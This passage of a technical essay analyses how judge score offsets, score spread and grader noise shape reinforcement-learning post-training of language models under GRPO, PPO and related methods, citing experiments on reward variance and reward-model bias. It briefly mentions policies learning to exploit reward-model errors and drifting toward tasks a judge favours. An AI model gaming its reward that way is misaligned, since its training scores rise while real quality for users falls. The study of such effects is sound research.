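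The pushes don't cancel over a few samples. The algorithm samples only four of the programs that the policy might write, and a uniform push favours whichever four it drew. In the example, the average squared advantage rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for both prompts. The variance of the updates therefore roughly triples, while the useful signal stays the same. Larger batches average out some of this noise.

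The practical effect is less clear. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 varied prompts against a reward model. It scored 46.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, when trained with one response per prompt and a batch-wide mean, and 46.8 when trained using GRPO with four responses per prompt. Reward models have no common scale across prompts, so the scores probably contained offsets, yet the overall result didn't suffer. There could still have been losses on particular task types that the overall result doesn't show.

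Batch-wide normalisation did worse in other experiments. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) trained a model to expand search queries and documents to help a search engine match them. Some queries are much harder than others, and a hard query lowers the scores of all responses to it, much as an offset would. With batch-wide normalisation, query difficulty dominated the advantages and training had almost no effect. For one type of search engine, the trained model did worse than an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-7B. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) also found that REINFORCE++ got lower rewards with its usual batch-wide baseline than with one designed to reduce noise.

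Anyone who can sample several responses per prompt can easily remove a fixed offset between tasks by subtracting each prompt's mean score before applying batch statistics. Hu and colleagues offer this as a variant for reasoning and tool use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the reasoning model Magistral among the systems that use this two-step method. *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between normalising advantages by prompt, by minibatch or not at all. If the prompt mean had already been subtracted, all three options were free of offsets, so the comparison provides little evidence about subtracting a batch-wide mean from raw scores.

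### When the extra push is more than noise

The extra push may not average out even with enough data, although it is called noise. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied bandits, toy problems where a policy chooses among a few options with fixed rewards. In one, the options had rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so both advantages were positive and whatever the policy chose became more probable. Over 100 runs, between 5% and 22% settled on the worse option, depending on the step size.

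To separate this effect from noise, Chung and colleagues used a bandit with three options that gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the baseline that minimises noise in the updates, so the updates were equally noisy in both cases. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option, but some with the lower one ended at the second best. They call the behaviour under a low baseline committal because the policy sticks to what it has already tried, whereas a high baseline keeps it exploring other options.

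In the example, the baseline is too low for programs and too high for poems. By analogy, an offset combined with a batch-wide mean might make a model settle early on a few ways of writing programs while its poems stay varied for longer. A language model is far more complex than a problem with three options, though, and the main results concern natural policy gradient, a method that takes larger steps when it samples an improbable option. Chung and colleagues prove a more reassuring convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient, although that method showed similar committal behaviour in their experiments.

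Repeated updates cause a different problem. According to Lambert, algorithms commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, so the algorithm weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With these weights, a constant still averages out to zero. But PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which means that a response with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than, say, 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by that much. This removes some of the gradient contributions that would have cancelled, and the rest need not add up to zero.

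*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) concludes that, under its own clipping rule, a baseline that is too low keeps the policy close to the older policy that generated the responses, while one that is too high makes the policy more deterministic. The paper notes that this is the reverse of what Chung and colleagues found. Clipping can therefore turn an offset into a systematic effect when the baseline is a batch-wide mean, but the direction of that effect depends on the details of the algorithm.

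*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a more general result for training on responses from an older policy. It describes two ways to make the best policy a resting point, meaning that further updates would not change it. One is to weight each whole response by the ratio of its probabilities under the current and older policies, which becomes extremely noisy for long responses. The other requires a KL penalty and a particular baseline for each prompt. Under the best policy, every response to a prompt earns the same score once the penalty is subtracted, and the baseline must equal that score. If a judge adds c to all the scores for a prompt, the required baseline and the prompt's own mean (of scores less the penalty) both rise by c. A batch-wide mean can't equal the different baselines required for programs and poems, so an offset could change where training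 ends up.

### A baseline that has to be learned

These difficulties affect PPO only while its value function is still learning. The value function is trained to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the rewards responses receive, and the prediction that minimizes this error is the average reward given the text so far. The prompt normally makes the task type obvious. If programs average 8 and poems average 6, the network can learn to predict 8 at the start of a program and 6 at the start of a poem, and subtracting these predictions from the rewards removes the offset.

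Until the value function has learned the offset, the offset goes into the advantages. In the simplest version of PPO it only adds noise on average, as any wrong baseline does. But most implementations smooth the advantage over several tokens, which can introduce a bias. In the formula that Hu and colleagues give for this smoothing, a value function that is too low by a constant adds more to the advantages of tokens near the end of a response than to those far from it. This favours tokens that end the response sooner. Answers would therefore drift shorter for a while on a newly overrated task, and longer on an underrated one. The effect should be brief, because the value function has only one number per task type to learn, but it would return whenever the developer switched to a judge with different offsets. GRPO would need no such adjustment, because it has no learned value function.

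### Choosing training data by score

Each proof depends either on the algorithm comparing responses to the same prompt or on the average effect, over sampled responses, of adding a constant to the score. Neither applies when a developer uses raw scores to choose which responses to train on.

This happens in rejection sampling, where the policy writes many responses, a judge scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy to imitate the best ones. Suppose the developer keeps everything that scores above 7.5. In the example, three programs pass (8, 8 and 9) and no poems do. The policy then practises only programming, entirely because of an offset that GRPO would have cancelled. If the developer instead kept the best response to each prompt, the program that scored 9 and the poem that scored 7 would both go into the training set, regardless of the offset.

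Lambert describes both kinds of selection, but with a ranking of all responses instead of a fixed cut-off. In his example, the developer wants to select five responses from five prompts with four responses each. Taking the best response to each prompt covers all five prompts. Taking the five highest-scoring responses overall includes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6.

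It is hard to tell how often developers select across task types in this way. The code that accompanies Lambert's book includes the overall ranking, but runs it on grade-school maths problems, which are all one task type. Lambert also notes that nobody has released clear details of the fine-tuning step in rejection sampling. The danger is therefore inferred more from arithmetic than from documented cases of harm.

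A developer can at least test how heavily scores depend on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for selection across prompts. One of its measures pairs the same generic reply with every prompt and checks whether real responses score well on the same prompts as that reply. A strong correlation would suggest that the scores depend heavily on the prompt. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences in how well the model does, but a generic reply has little quality that could explain a high score.

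Filters can also work against the task the judge favours. A developer who drops prompts as too easy once their average score passes 7.5 would remove the coding prompt but keep the poetry prompt.

### A taste that differs between prompts

The subtraction cancels only what the judge adds equally to every response to a prompt. A preference specific to one task, such as an extra point for a warm opening in replies about a break-up, does not cancel, because it raises the scores of only some responses to the same prompt.

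Demir and colleagues measured both kinds of bias in the same reward model, though across demographic groups rather than task types. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or a white person, or a woman or a man. In 1,737 of the pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. For these, they sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a model fine-tuned on conversations without any human subject. They kept the responses that contained no race or gender words and had the reward model score each one under both versions of the prompt. Since the response stays the same, any change in its score must come from the prompt.

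| Pair | Average gain under the white or male prompt | Gain for responses written for that prompt | Gain for responses written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same text usually scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. The last two columns differ, so this preference is not a pure offset, and the gap also depends on which prompt the response originally answered. For race, the average of 0.331 and 0.153, about 0.24, is the constant preference for white prompts. Half the difference between them, about 0.09, is the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant is also about 0.24, and the bonus is about 0.15.

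The constant cancels out in GRPO, although it is the larger part of the bias and the part an audit of average scores would detect. The bonus still affects training because it can raise the score of a tailored response above that of a less tailored response to the same prompt.

Demir and colleagues then trained the model with ordinary GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs where the group shouldn't matter. To compare responses written for each group, they swapped the demographic words and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost the same. After training, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to the responses written for the group in the prompt, because the policy had learned to tailor its answers.

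Most of the other tests gave similar results. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had a larger gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, than models trained with four modified methods. It also had the lowest accuracy on questions where the correct answer is to treat groups equally. Three LLM judges gave its open-ended answers the lowest marks for keeping advice, tone and assumptions about ability the same across groups, and for leaving out irrelevant remarks about the groups. However, the judges' marks for individual responses agreed only modestly. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the trained model did better than the starting model, with higher accuracy and less bias.

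The modified methods help to show whether the reward model's preferences caused this or whether any training on prompts that mention race and gender would have. The most successful method compares responses written for the two groups under the same prompt, so that constants cancel, and penalises any difference in their average reward. It reached about the same reward on prompts without demographic content and kept the two groups' answers much closer together. This points to the reward model's preferences as a cause, though probably not the only one, because the gap on DiscrimEval still grew under every method.

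The step from demographic groups to task types is inferred from the algebra, which is the same for any two prompts, not from anything Demir and colleagues measured. Their method would be hard to apply to task types, because a poem makes no sense as an answer to a coding prompt and a judge would be right to mark it down. Their model also learned to answer two versions of one request differently, which is a different outcome from getting better at one task and worse at another.

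## The case that separating good answers from bad matters more

Subtracting a prompt's mean score removes any amount the judge adds to every response's score, so the policy can learn only from differences between the scores. If a judge gives eight poems 7 out of 10 each, the policy learns nothing about poetry from them. It learns a lot about programming if the same judge gives eight programs marks between 2 and 9, with higher marks for the better programs. On this view, a judge makes a model improve more at some task types than others by telling good responses from bad more clearly in those types.

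When every attempt earns the same reward, the policy gradient carries no information about which action was better. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes this as a long-standing principle in reinforcement learning. Earlier methods that used it to choose training prompts assumed right-or-wrong rewards, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* extends the idea to tasks that a judge scores against a rubric.

### Small gaps and slow learning

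Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned the principle into a theorem. It concerns the reward variance of a prompt, which measures how widely the judge's scores scatter over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

V(x) = average of ( r(x, y) − mean score for x )² = ½ · average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy. The second form shows that V(x) depends only on the gaps between scores, so a task offset leaves it unchanged. Doubling every gap quadruples V(x).

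The theorem sets a minimum on how long training must take to raise average quality by a given amount:

time ≥ C · (average of V(x) over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

C depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The minimum time doubles if the average variance falls to an eighth of its original value, and grows tenfold if it falls to a thousandth. The bound holds for both true quality and the judge's own score, however accurate the judge is.

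The proof first shows that when all the likely responses score about the same, their advantages are small and the gradient is close to zero. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of this step, in which the gradient from one prompt is at most a constant times √V(x). A small gradient could still grow quickly once the weights began to move, but Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. They call such an objective flat, because moving the weights a little in any direction hardly changes the average score.

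A lower bound on learning time doesn't guarantee that high reward variance makes learning fast. *MMR1* (2025) gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, showing that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But improvement here means a higher score from the judge, so it is useful only to the extent that the judge scores answers accurately.

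The theorem also averages the variance over all training prompts. In a mixed run, a judge that scores good and bad programs far apart but good and bad poems close together could produce a high average, and we could then infer little from the theorem about how fast the poems improve. Some of what the policy learns from programs might help its poems, since all tasks share the same weights. But the limit on each prompt's gradient still applies, so the poems would contribute little to the update.

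Wang and colleagues measured these gradients while training agents. They sorted the prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and compared the gradient from the scores with the gradient from two other terms, the KL penalty and a term that rewards varied output. The gradient from the scores rose steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the gradient from the other two terms was the same in all six. In the lowest-variance groups, those two terms therefore dominated the update, and the small gradient from the scores carried almost no useful information.

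They link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which the model's reasoning looks varied on any one prompt but hardly depends on the prompt. Dropping the lowest-variance prompts at each step reduced the problem and improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. This is good evidence that low-variance prompts can do harm as well as waste effort. But in a run that mixes task types, such a filter would tend to discard the types on which the judge uses a narrow range of scores, because it ranks prompts by raw variance.

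### Why a more accurate judge can teach worse

Developers usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. A judge that ranks three poems correctly with scores of 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 is perfectly accurate, but the policy would learn very slowly from such small gaps unless the algorithm rescaled them.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The inaccurate model ranks nearly every pair of responses in the wrong order but scores one good response far above all the others, so the policy soon learns to produce it. The proof assumes a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable weight, so it shows what is possible and not what usually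 happens.

Their experiments used Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A strong existing reward model stood in for true human preferences, and they trained five weaker ones to imitate it, using different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from other models. They built a sixth by compressing the strong model's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale. The table shows some of these models.

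| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

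Training on the squeezed scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate scores with more variance. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imitations worked better than the true scores. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on Pythia's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

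These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but uninformative, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical. The advantage of high variance also faded in longer runs with an imperfect reward model, where true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. In a separate test on several language models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but, because it was inaccurate, not in true quality.

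Accuracy alone seems to be a poor guide. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models under 13 reward models each. Even a refined accuracy measure, which ignored errors unlikely to affect training, correlated with the gain in true quality at below 0.4, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

They also found a case where drawing finer distinctions slows learning. In a toy problem, the best response scored 1, a mediocre one scored 0.8 and all others scored −1. When the policy was much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one, it settled on the mediocre response for a long time. With the mediocre response also scored −1, the policy went straight to the best response.

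The same thing happened with a real model. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One version gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave credit only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with half points, but it learned both with the stricter scoring. When the requirements were about equally hard, both versions tended to work. This matters for comparing task types because a rubric gives partial credit and a verifier usually doesn't. A rubric's finer scores may help on one task and hold the policy at a mediocre level on another.

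### Ties between scores

When prompted graders fail to separate a better response from a worse one, it is most often because they give both the same score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tracks this with two measures. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that receive identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response receives the same reward. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied (53.6%), but the group isn't uniform and the policy can still learn from it.

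The researchers used GRPO to train two small policies, separately on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge checked each rubric criterion with either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two benchmarks. Compared with true/false verdicts, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings and the uniformity rate in seven. Ratings also produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

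Ratings won ten of 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence on its own, since a fair coin would do at least as well about 23% of the time. The split between judges is more interesting, with ratings winning seven of eight comparisons under GPT-OSS-20B but only three of eight under the smaller judge. Many differences were small, and one of the clearer ones was a rise from 0.557 to 0.589 on a benchmark of research questions. In a further check with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings won three of four comparisons.

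Zhang and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Switching GPT-OSS-20B from true/false verdicts to ratings lowered its accuracy in all four settings, even though the policies trained on its scores mostly improved. The smaller judge became more accurate with ratings in three of four settings, but its policies mostly got slightly worse. The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable across formats, because a rating of 7 against a reference of 8 counts as 90% right, while a true/false verdict is either right or wrong. Still, a developer who chose between these formats by accuracy alone would usually have picked the worse one for training.

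Other results from the same study suggest that ties are not the main problem. When the smaller judge gave its verdict before its written critique, ties and uniform groups became more common in all four settings, yet the policies scored higher on all eight comparisons. Putting the verdict first also improved the judge's accuracy in most settings, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that writing the critique first leads a weak judge to make errors. In another setting, GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without a critique, and the share of uniform groups in medicine rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. The policy lost the signal from those groups, yet its two medical scores barely changed (0.321 to 0.323 and 0.261 to 0.262).

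To save computation, a developer can ask the judge to check all of a rubric's criteria in one call instead of making a separate call for each. With the smaller judge and the Qwen3-1.7B policy, this raised the share of uniform groups only from 8.4% to 10.4% in medicine, but from 2.6% to 33.8% in science. The policy's score on new questions from the same source as its training data rose slightly in medicine (0.313 to 0.319) and fell in science (0.516 to 0.494). The other policy also had far more uniform groups in science, but its results there were mixed. This shortcut can therefore remove much of the signal in one task type and little in another, though the damage to the trained model may be modest.

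### The advantage gap under a noisy grader

A judge's scores are useful for training only to the extent that their variation follows quality. A grader that passes or fails responses by tossing a coin has the highest reward variance that pass-or-fail scores allow, but a model learns nothing from its scores because they are unrelated to quality. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for graders that return 1 or 0 and sometimes make errors.

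Let T be the true-positive rate, the share of good responses that the grader passes, and let F be the false-positive rate, the share of bad responses that it passes. If a fraction g of the policy's responses to a prompt are good, the overall pass rate is

q = g · T + (1 − g) · F

A score that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO subtracts the first and divides by the second. Good responses score T on average and bad ones score F, so their average advantages are

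good: (T − q) / √(q(1 − q))  bad: (F − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Subtracting the second from the first cancels q in the numerators:

advantage gap = (T − F) / √(q(1 − q)) = J / σ

J, the difference between the two rates, is called Youden's index in statistics. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the gap equals J.

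Suppose half of the policy's programs and half of its medical advice are good, but the grader judges programs much more reliably.

| | Programs | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, T | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate, F | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| J | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Pass rate, q | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gap under GRPO | 1.80 | 0.44 |
| Gap under Dr. GRPO | 0.90 | 0.20 |

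The average push towards good responses is about four times as strong for programs as for medical advice under either algorithm. GRPO's division by the standard deviation hardly helps, because the grader's mistakes add to the standard deviation just as real differences in quality do. Reward variance would not reveal the problem either, because it is similar for programs (0.25) and advice (0.21). This may be why variance and accuracy together predicted the results of Razin and colleagues better than either did alone.

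The formula also implies that a task offset is sometimes harmful. When a grader marks responses pass or fail, extra generosity turns some fails into passes, which changes both T and F. A very generous grader passes nearly everything, so in most groups every response gets the same mark. Bay and Yearick give the chance of this for n responses as qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of responses the grader passes. With eight responses, the chance is under 1% when the grader passes half of them and about 66% when it passes 95%. An offset that would cancel on an open-ended scale can therefore remove the training signal from most of a task type's prompts on a pass-or-fail scale.

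Rad and colleagues tested their theory by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight, no KL penalty and random errors added to the code test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate (1 − T) | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
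| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

A grader that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, provided it never passed an incorrect one. The two runs with J = 0.3 differ in the direction that the formula predicts for a policy that is usually wrong. If 12.8% of responses are good, the strict grader passes about 4% of all responses and the lenient one about 74%, which gives advantage gaps of roughly 1.6 and 0.7. Groups of eight reduce this difference, because the strict grader fails all eight responses about 73% of the time.

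For any J above zero, Rad and colleagues predict that noise slows learning but doesn't change the level the model eventually reaches. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If that is right, a model trained for long enough would catch up on the tasks its judge grades badly. Their own runs stopped after two epochs, too early to confirm this. Real training runs are also limited in length, so a model will have improved less on a task type where it learns at a quarter of the speed. None of this tests differences between task types directly, because every run used one kind of problem and errors that were independent of the response.

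### When bad answers score higher

If J is negative, the grader passes bad responses more often than good ones, and the advantage gap changes sign. GRPO then makes bad responses more probable with every training step. In the Python experiment, a J of only −0.1 took the model from solving about one problem in eight to solving almost none.

Random errors are unlikely to make J negative, because a grader that guesses has a J of zero. A negative J usually requires a systematic preference for something that bad responses have. Suppose a judge can't follow a difficult proof and marks it on clarity and confidence. Wrong proofs that skip the hard step may be shorter and sound more confident than correct ones, so the judge could prefer them. The same judge might have a J close to 1 on school arithmetic. A model trained on this judge's scores would then improve at arithmetic and get worse at proofs,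 while its training scores rose on both.

A false-positive rate alone doesn't show how well a judge separates good answers from bad. The judge that Quinn and colleagues tested passed 17.3% of failed customer-service runs, which would be tolerable if it also passed most successful runs but disastrous if it passed only a tenth of them. To estimate J, a developer needs responses known to be good and responses known to be bad in each task type, and these are hardest to get for the tasks that rely on a judge.

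### What GRPO's division does to score spread

Suppose instead that a judge ranks responses equally well in two task types but uses a wider range of marks in one of them. Then aₜ in the four-part equation differs between the types. If the scores contain no noise, GRPO removes this difference completely, because it divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, which grows in proportion to their spread. Dr. GRPO keeps the difference, so a task type with four times the spread gets advantages four times as large. In their experiments, Razin and colleagues mostly used RLOO, which also keeps the difference because its advantages equal Dr. GRPO's up to a constant factor, as Bay and Yearick show.

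GRPO's correction exaggerates small differences when scores are close together. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommendation models, considers a group in which seven responses score the same and the eighth scores slightly higher. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35, the same values as if the eighth were the only correct answer. (The paper divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, which makes it slightly larger.) If the difference is only grading noise, the policy still learns from it as strongly as it would from a real success.

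*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the trade-off explicit by treating each score as true quality plus noise. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by then contains both:

σ² ≈ (variance from quality) + (variance from noise)

Suppose differences in quality give a judge's scores a standard deviation of 1 for summaries but only 0.25 for short stories, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 for both. The table shows how large the quality and noise parts of the advantages are under each algorithm.

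| | Summaries: quality | Summaries: noise | Stories: quality | Stories: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

GRPO nearly triples both the useful signal and the noise for stories. Neither algorithm changes the ratio of signal to noise, which is four to one for summaries and one to one for stories. Stories have a weak influence on the model under Dr. GRPO. GRPO makes that influence strong, but half of its variance is noise.

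Whether to divide depends on how reliable the small gaps are. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a reward model with and without GRPO's division. Dropping it raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative-writing prompts. It made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. GPT-4o judged the writing, and the margins of error just overlap, but the pattern fits the explanation. In a run that mixed mathematics and stories, the division might add noise to the training on stories without harming mathematics.

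Dividing scores by their standard deviation can't restore differences that rounding has removed. If a judge gives whole marks out of 10 and uses such a narrow range for stories that all eight get a 7, the standard deviation is zero and there are no differences to enlarge.

The two-step method subtracts each prompt's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which removes offsets but keeps differences in spread. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that a prompt's share of the total squared advantage equals its share of the batch's reward variance. A prompt with four times the spread of another would have 16 times the share. PPO's basic advantage doesn't remove differences in spread either.

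### Spread as a weaker penalty

A KL penalty makes spread matter even if training continues for as long as it likes. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β). Put in a noise-free score with spread aₜ and offset bₜ, and the offset cancels as before, leaving

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( aₜ · q(x, y) / β )

where q(x, y) is the quality of the response. Only the ratio aₜ/β appears, so doubling the spread for one task type has the same effect as halving the penalty for that type alone. A developer who sets a single β for the whole run is in effect setting a different penalty for each task type, without choosing any of them.

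The effect can be large. In the earlier example of divided annotators, the reward model scored the better program about 2.2 higher than the worse one, and the better poem about 0.4 higher. With the penalty β at 1, the best policy multiplies the odds for the better program by 9 and for the better poem by 1.5. With β at 0.5, the factors are 81 and 2.25. Lowering the penalty strengthens both preferences but widens the difference between them.

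An unreliable grader has a similar effect, because the long-run result depends on a response's average score, and good responses score J more than bad ones on average. With the graders for programs and medical advice, if half the responses are good at the start and β is 0.2, the best policy would write good programs about 99% of the time and give good advice about 73% of the time. Further training would not close the gap. Rad and colleagues reach the same qualitative result for GRPO, where the penalty holds the policy somewhere between the reference model and perfection, depending on J. When J is negative, the penalty limits the damage. With J at −0.1 and the same β, the share of good responses would settle at about 38% instead of falling to zero.

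GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty, which removes most of the effect of spread when the scores contain little noise. The balance between the scores and the penalty then shifts during training. As the policy becomes more consistent, its scores bunch together, and the division enlarges the remaining gaps.

A narrow spread of scores by itself leaves the model's performance on a task type close to where it started, so the model becomes lopsided because other tasks improve more, not because this one gets worse. If the narrow spread reflects genuine differences in taste, it is reasonable for the policy to stay close to the reference model and keep writing many kinds of poem. If it reflects careless labels, the model misses an improvement that better labels would have produced.

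## The case that a model will drift towards the tasks its judge favours

The proof that an offset cancels assumes that all responses in a comparison belong to the same task type. This is true if the prompt asks for a program, but not if the policy can influence which type of task it does. Suppose some responses to a prompt are programs and others are essays, all equally good, and the judge gives programs two extra points. After the algorithm subtracts the average score, the programs have positive advantages and the essays have negative ones, so training makes programs more likely.

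### When the policy chooses the task

An open request lets the policy choose what kind of response to give. Someone who asks how compound interest works could get a short Python program, a list of steps or an essay. If the judge scores these forms differently, it no longer adds the same number to every response, so the subtraction does not remove its preference.

An agent may make a similar choice partway through its work. One told to raise an online shop's sales could fix the checkout code, rewrite the product descriptions or research competitors' prices. A judge that scores coding work generously will give higher scores to the runs in which the agent chose to code. PPO's value function doesn't stop training from reinforcing that choice. Before the choice, it can only predict the average score over the goals the agent might pick, so the tokens that pick the favoured goal get a positive advantage.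 After the choice, it can predict the judge's offset and subtract it. PPO therefore concentrates the reinforcement on the choice, while GRPO spreads it over every token of the run. These claims about PPO and GRPO are deduced from their formulas rather than measured.

The effects are larger when a model writes its own training problems, which researchers call self-play. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers them. The proposer is often given the same instruction every time, so its coding and writing problems compete as responses to one prompt. If the reward favours coding problems, the proposer will write more of them, and the solver will get less practice at writing. In the other two settings, the drift changes which task the model picks, but a user who asks for an essay may still get a good one.

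### How quickly the policy drifts

Suppose the policy answers an open request with code with probability p and with an essay otherwise. The two kinds of answer are equally good, but the judge scores code d points higher. If essays score s on average, the policy's average score is

J = p · (s + d) + (1 − p) · s = s + p · d

Let z be the log-odds of choosing code, log(p / (1 − p)). When z changes slightly, p changes by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient is

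dJ/dz = p(1 − p) · d

The drift is fastest when the policy is evenly split, and slow when it nearly always makes the same choice. If training simply follows this gradient, going from 1% code to 10% takes about 3.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. A rare kind of answer could therefore stay rare for much of a run and then quickly become dominant. If essays are actually better, d is the offset minus the score gap due to their quality, and the policy drifts towards code only if the offset is larger than that gap.

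GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of the drift. If the offset is the only difference between the responses' scores, their standard deviation is d · √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the gradient then becomes √(p(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on d, so a tiny offset causes drift as fast as a huge one does. Ordinary differences in quality increase the standard deviation and weaken this effect.

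### Where a KL penalty stops the drift

Without a penalty, the drift continues until the policy almost always chooses code. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(score/β). Adding these up over all programs and all essays gives

final odds of code = starting odds × exp(d/β)

provided that quality varies in the same way within both kinds of answer. With d at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 148.

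An offset of 0.5 is large, because it is half of the 0-to-1 scale. In the Gap experiment, GPT-4o-mini favoured one kind of document over another by about 13% of the scale. The table shows the final share of code for both offsets.

| β | Offset 0.13, starting at 50% | Offset 0.5, starting at 50% | Offset 0.5, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 92% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 99.3% | 60% |

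These are the shares after unlimited training on plain scores, so a short run would shift them less. Differences in score spread can also cause drift, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare high scores. Suppose two kinds of answer have normally distributed scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the more variable kind by about 4.5.

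*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the probability of every option above zero, and concludes that it prevents collapse. But that probability can still be too small to matter. With essays at 0.7%, only about one in twenty groups of eight responses would contain one, so the policy would get little training on them. The penalty also offers less protection as β shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal mix of responses, and that a small β then tends to push it towards a few high-scoring outputs.

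Swapping the two models in the KL divergence penalises the policy more heavily for abandoning what the reference model does, but it doesn't prevent the drift either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a bound for this version and applies it to strategies for solving a problem. With an offset of 0.5, a β of 0.1 and equal shares at the start, the bound implies that the favoured kind ends up with at least 90% of the responses.

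### A model that answered in Python

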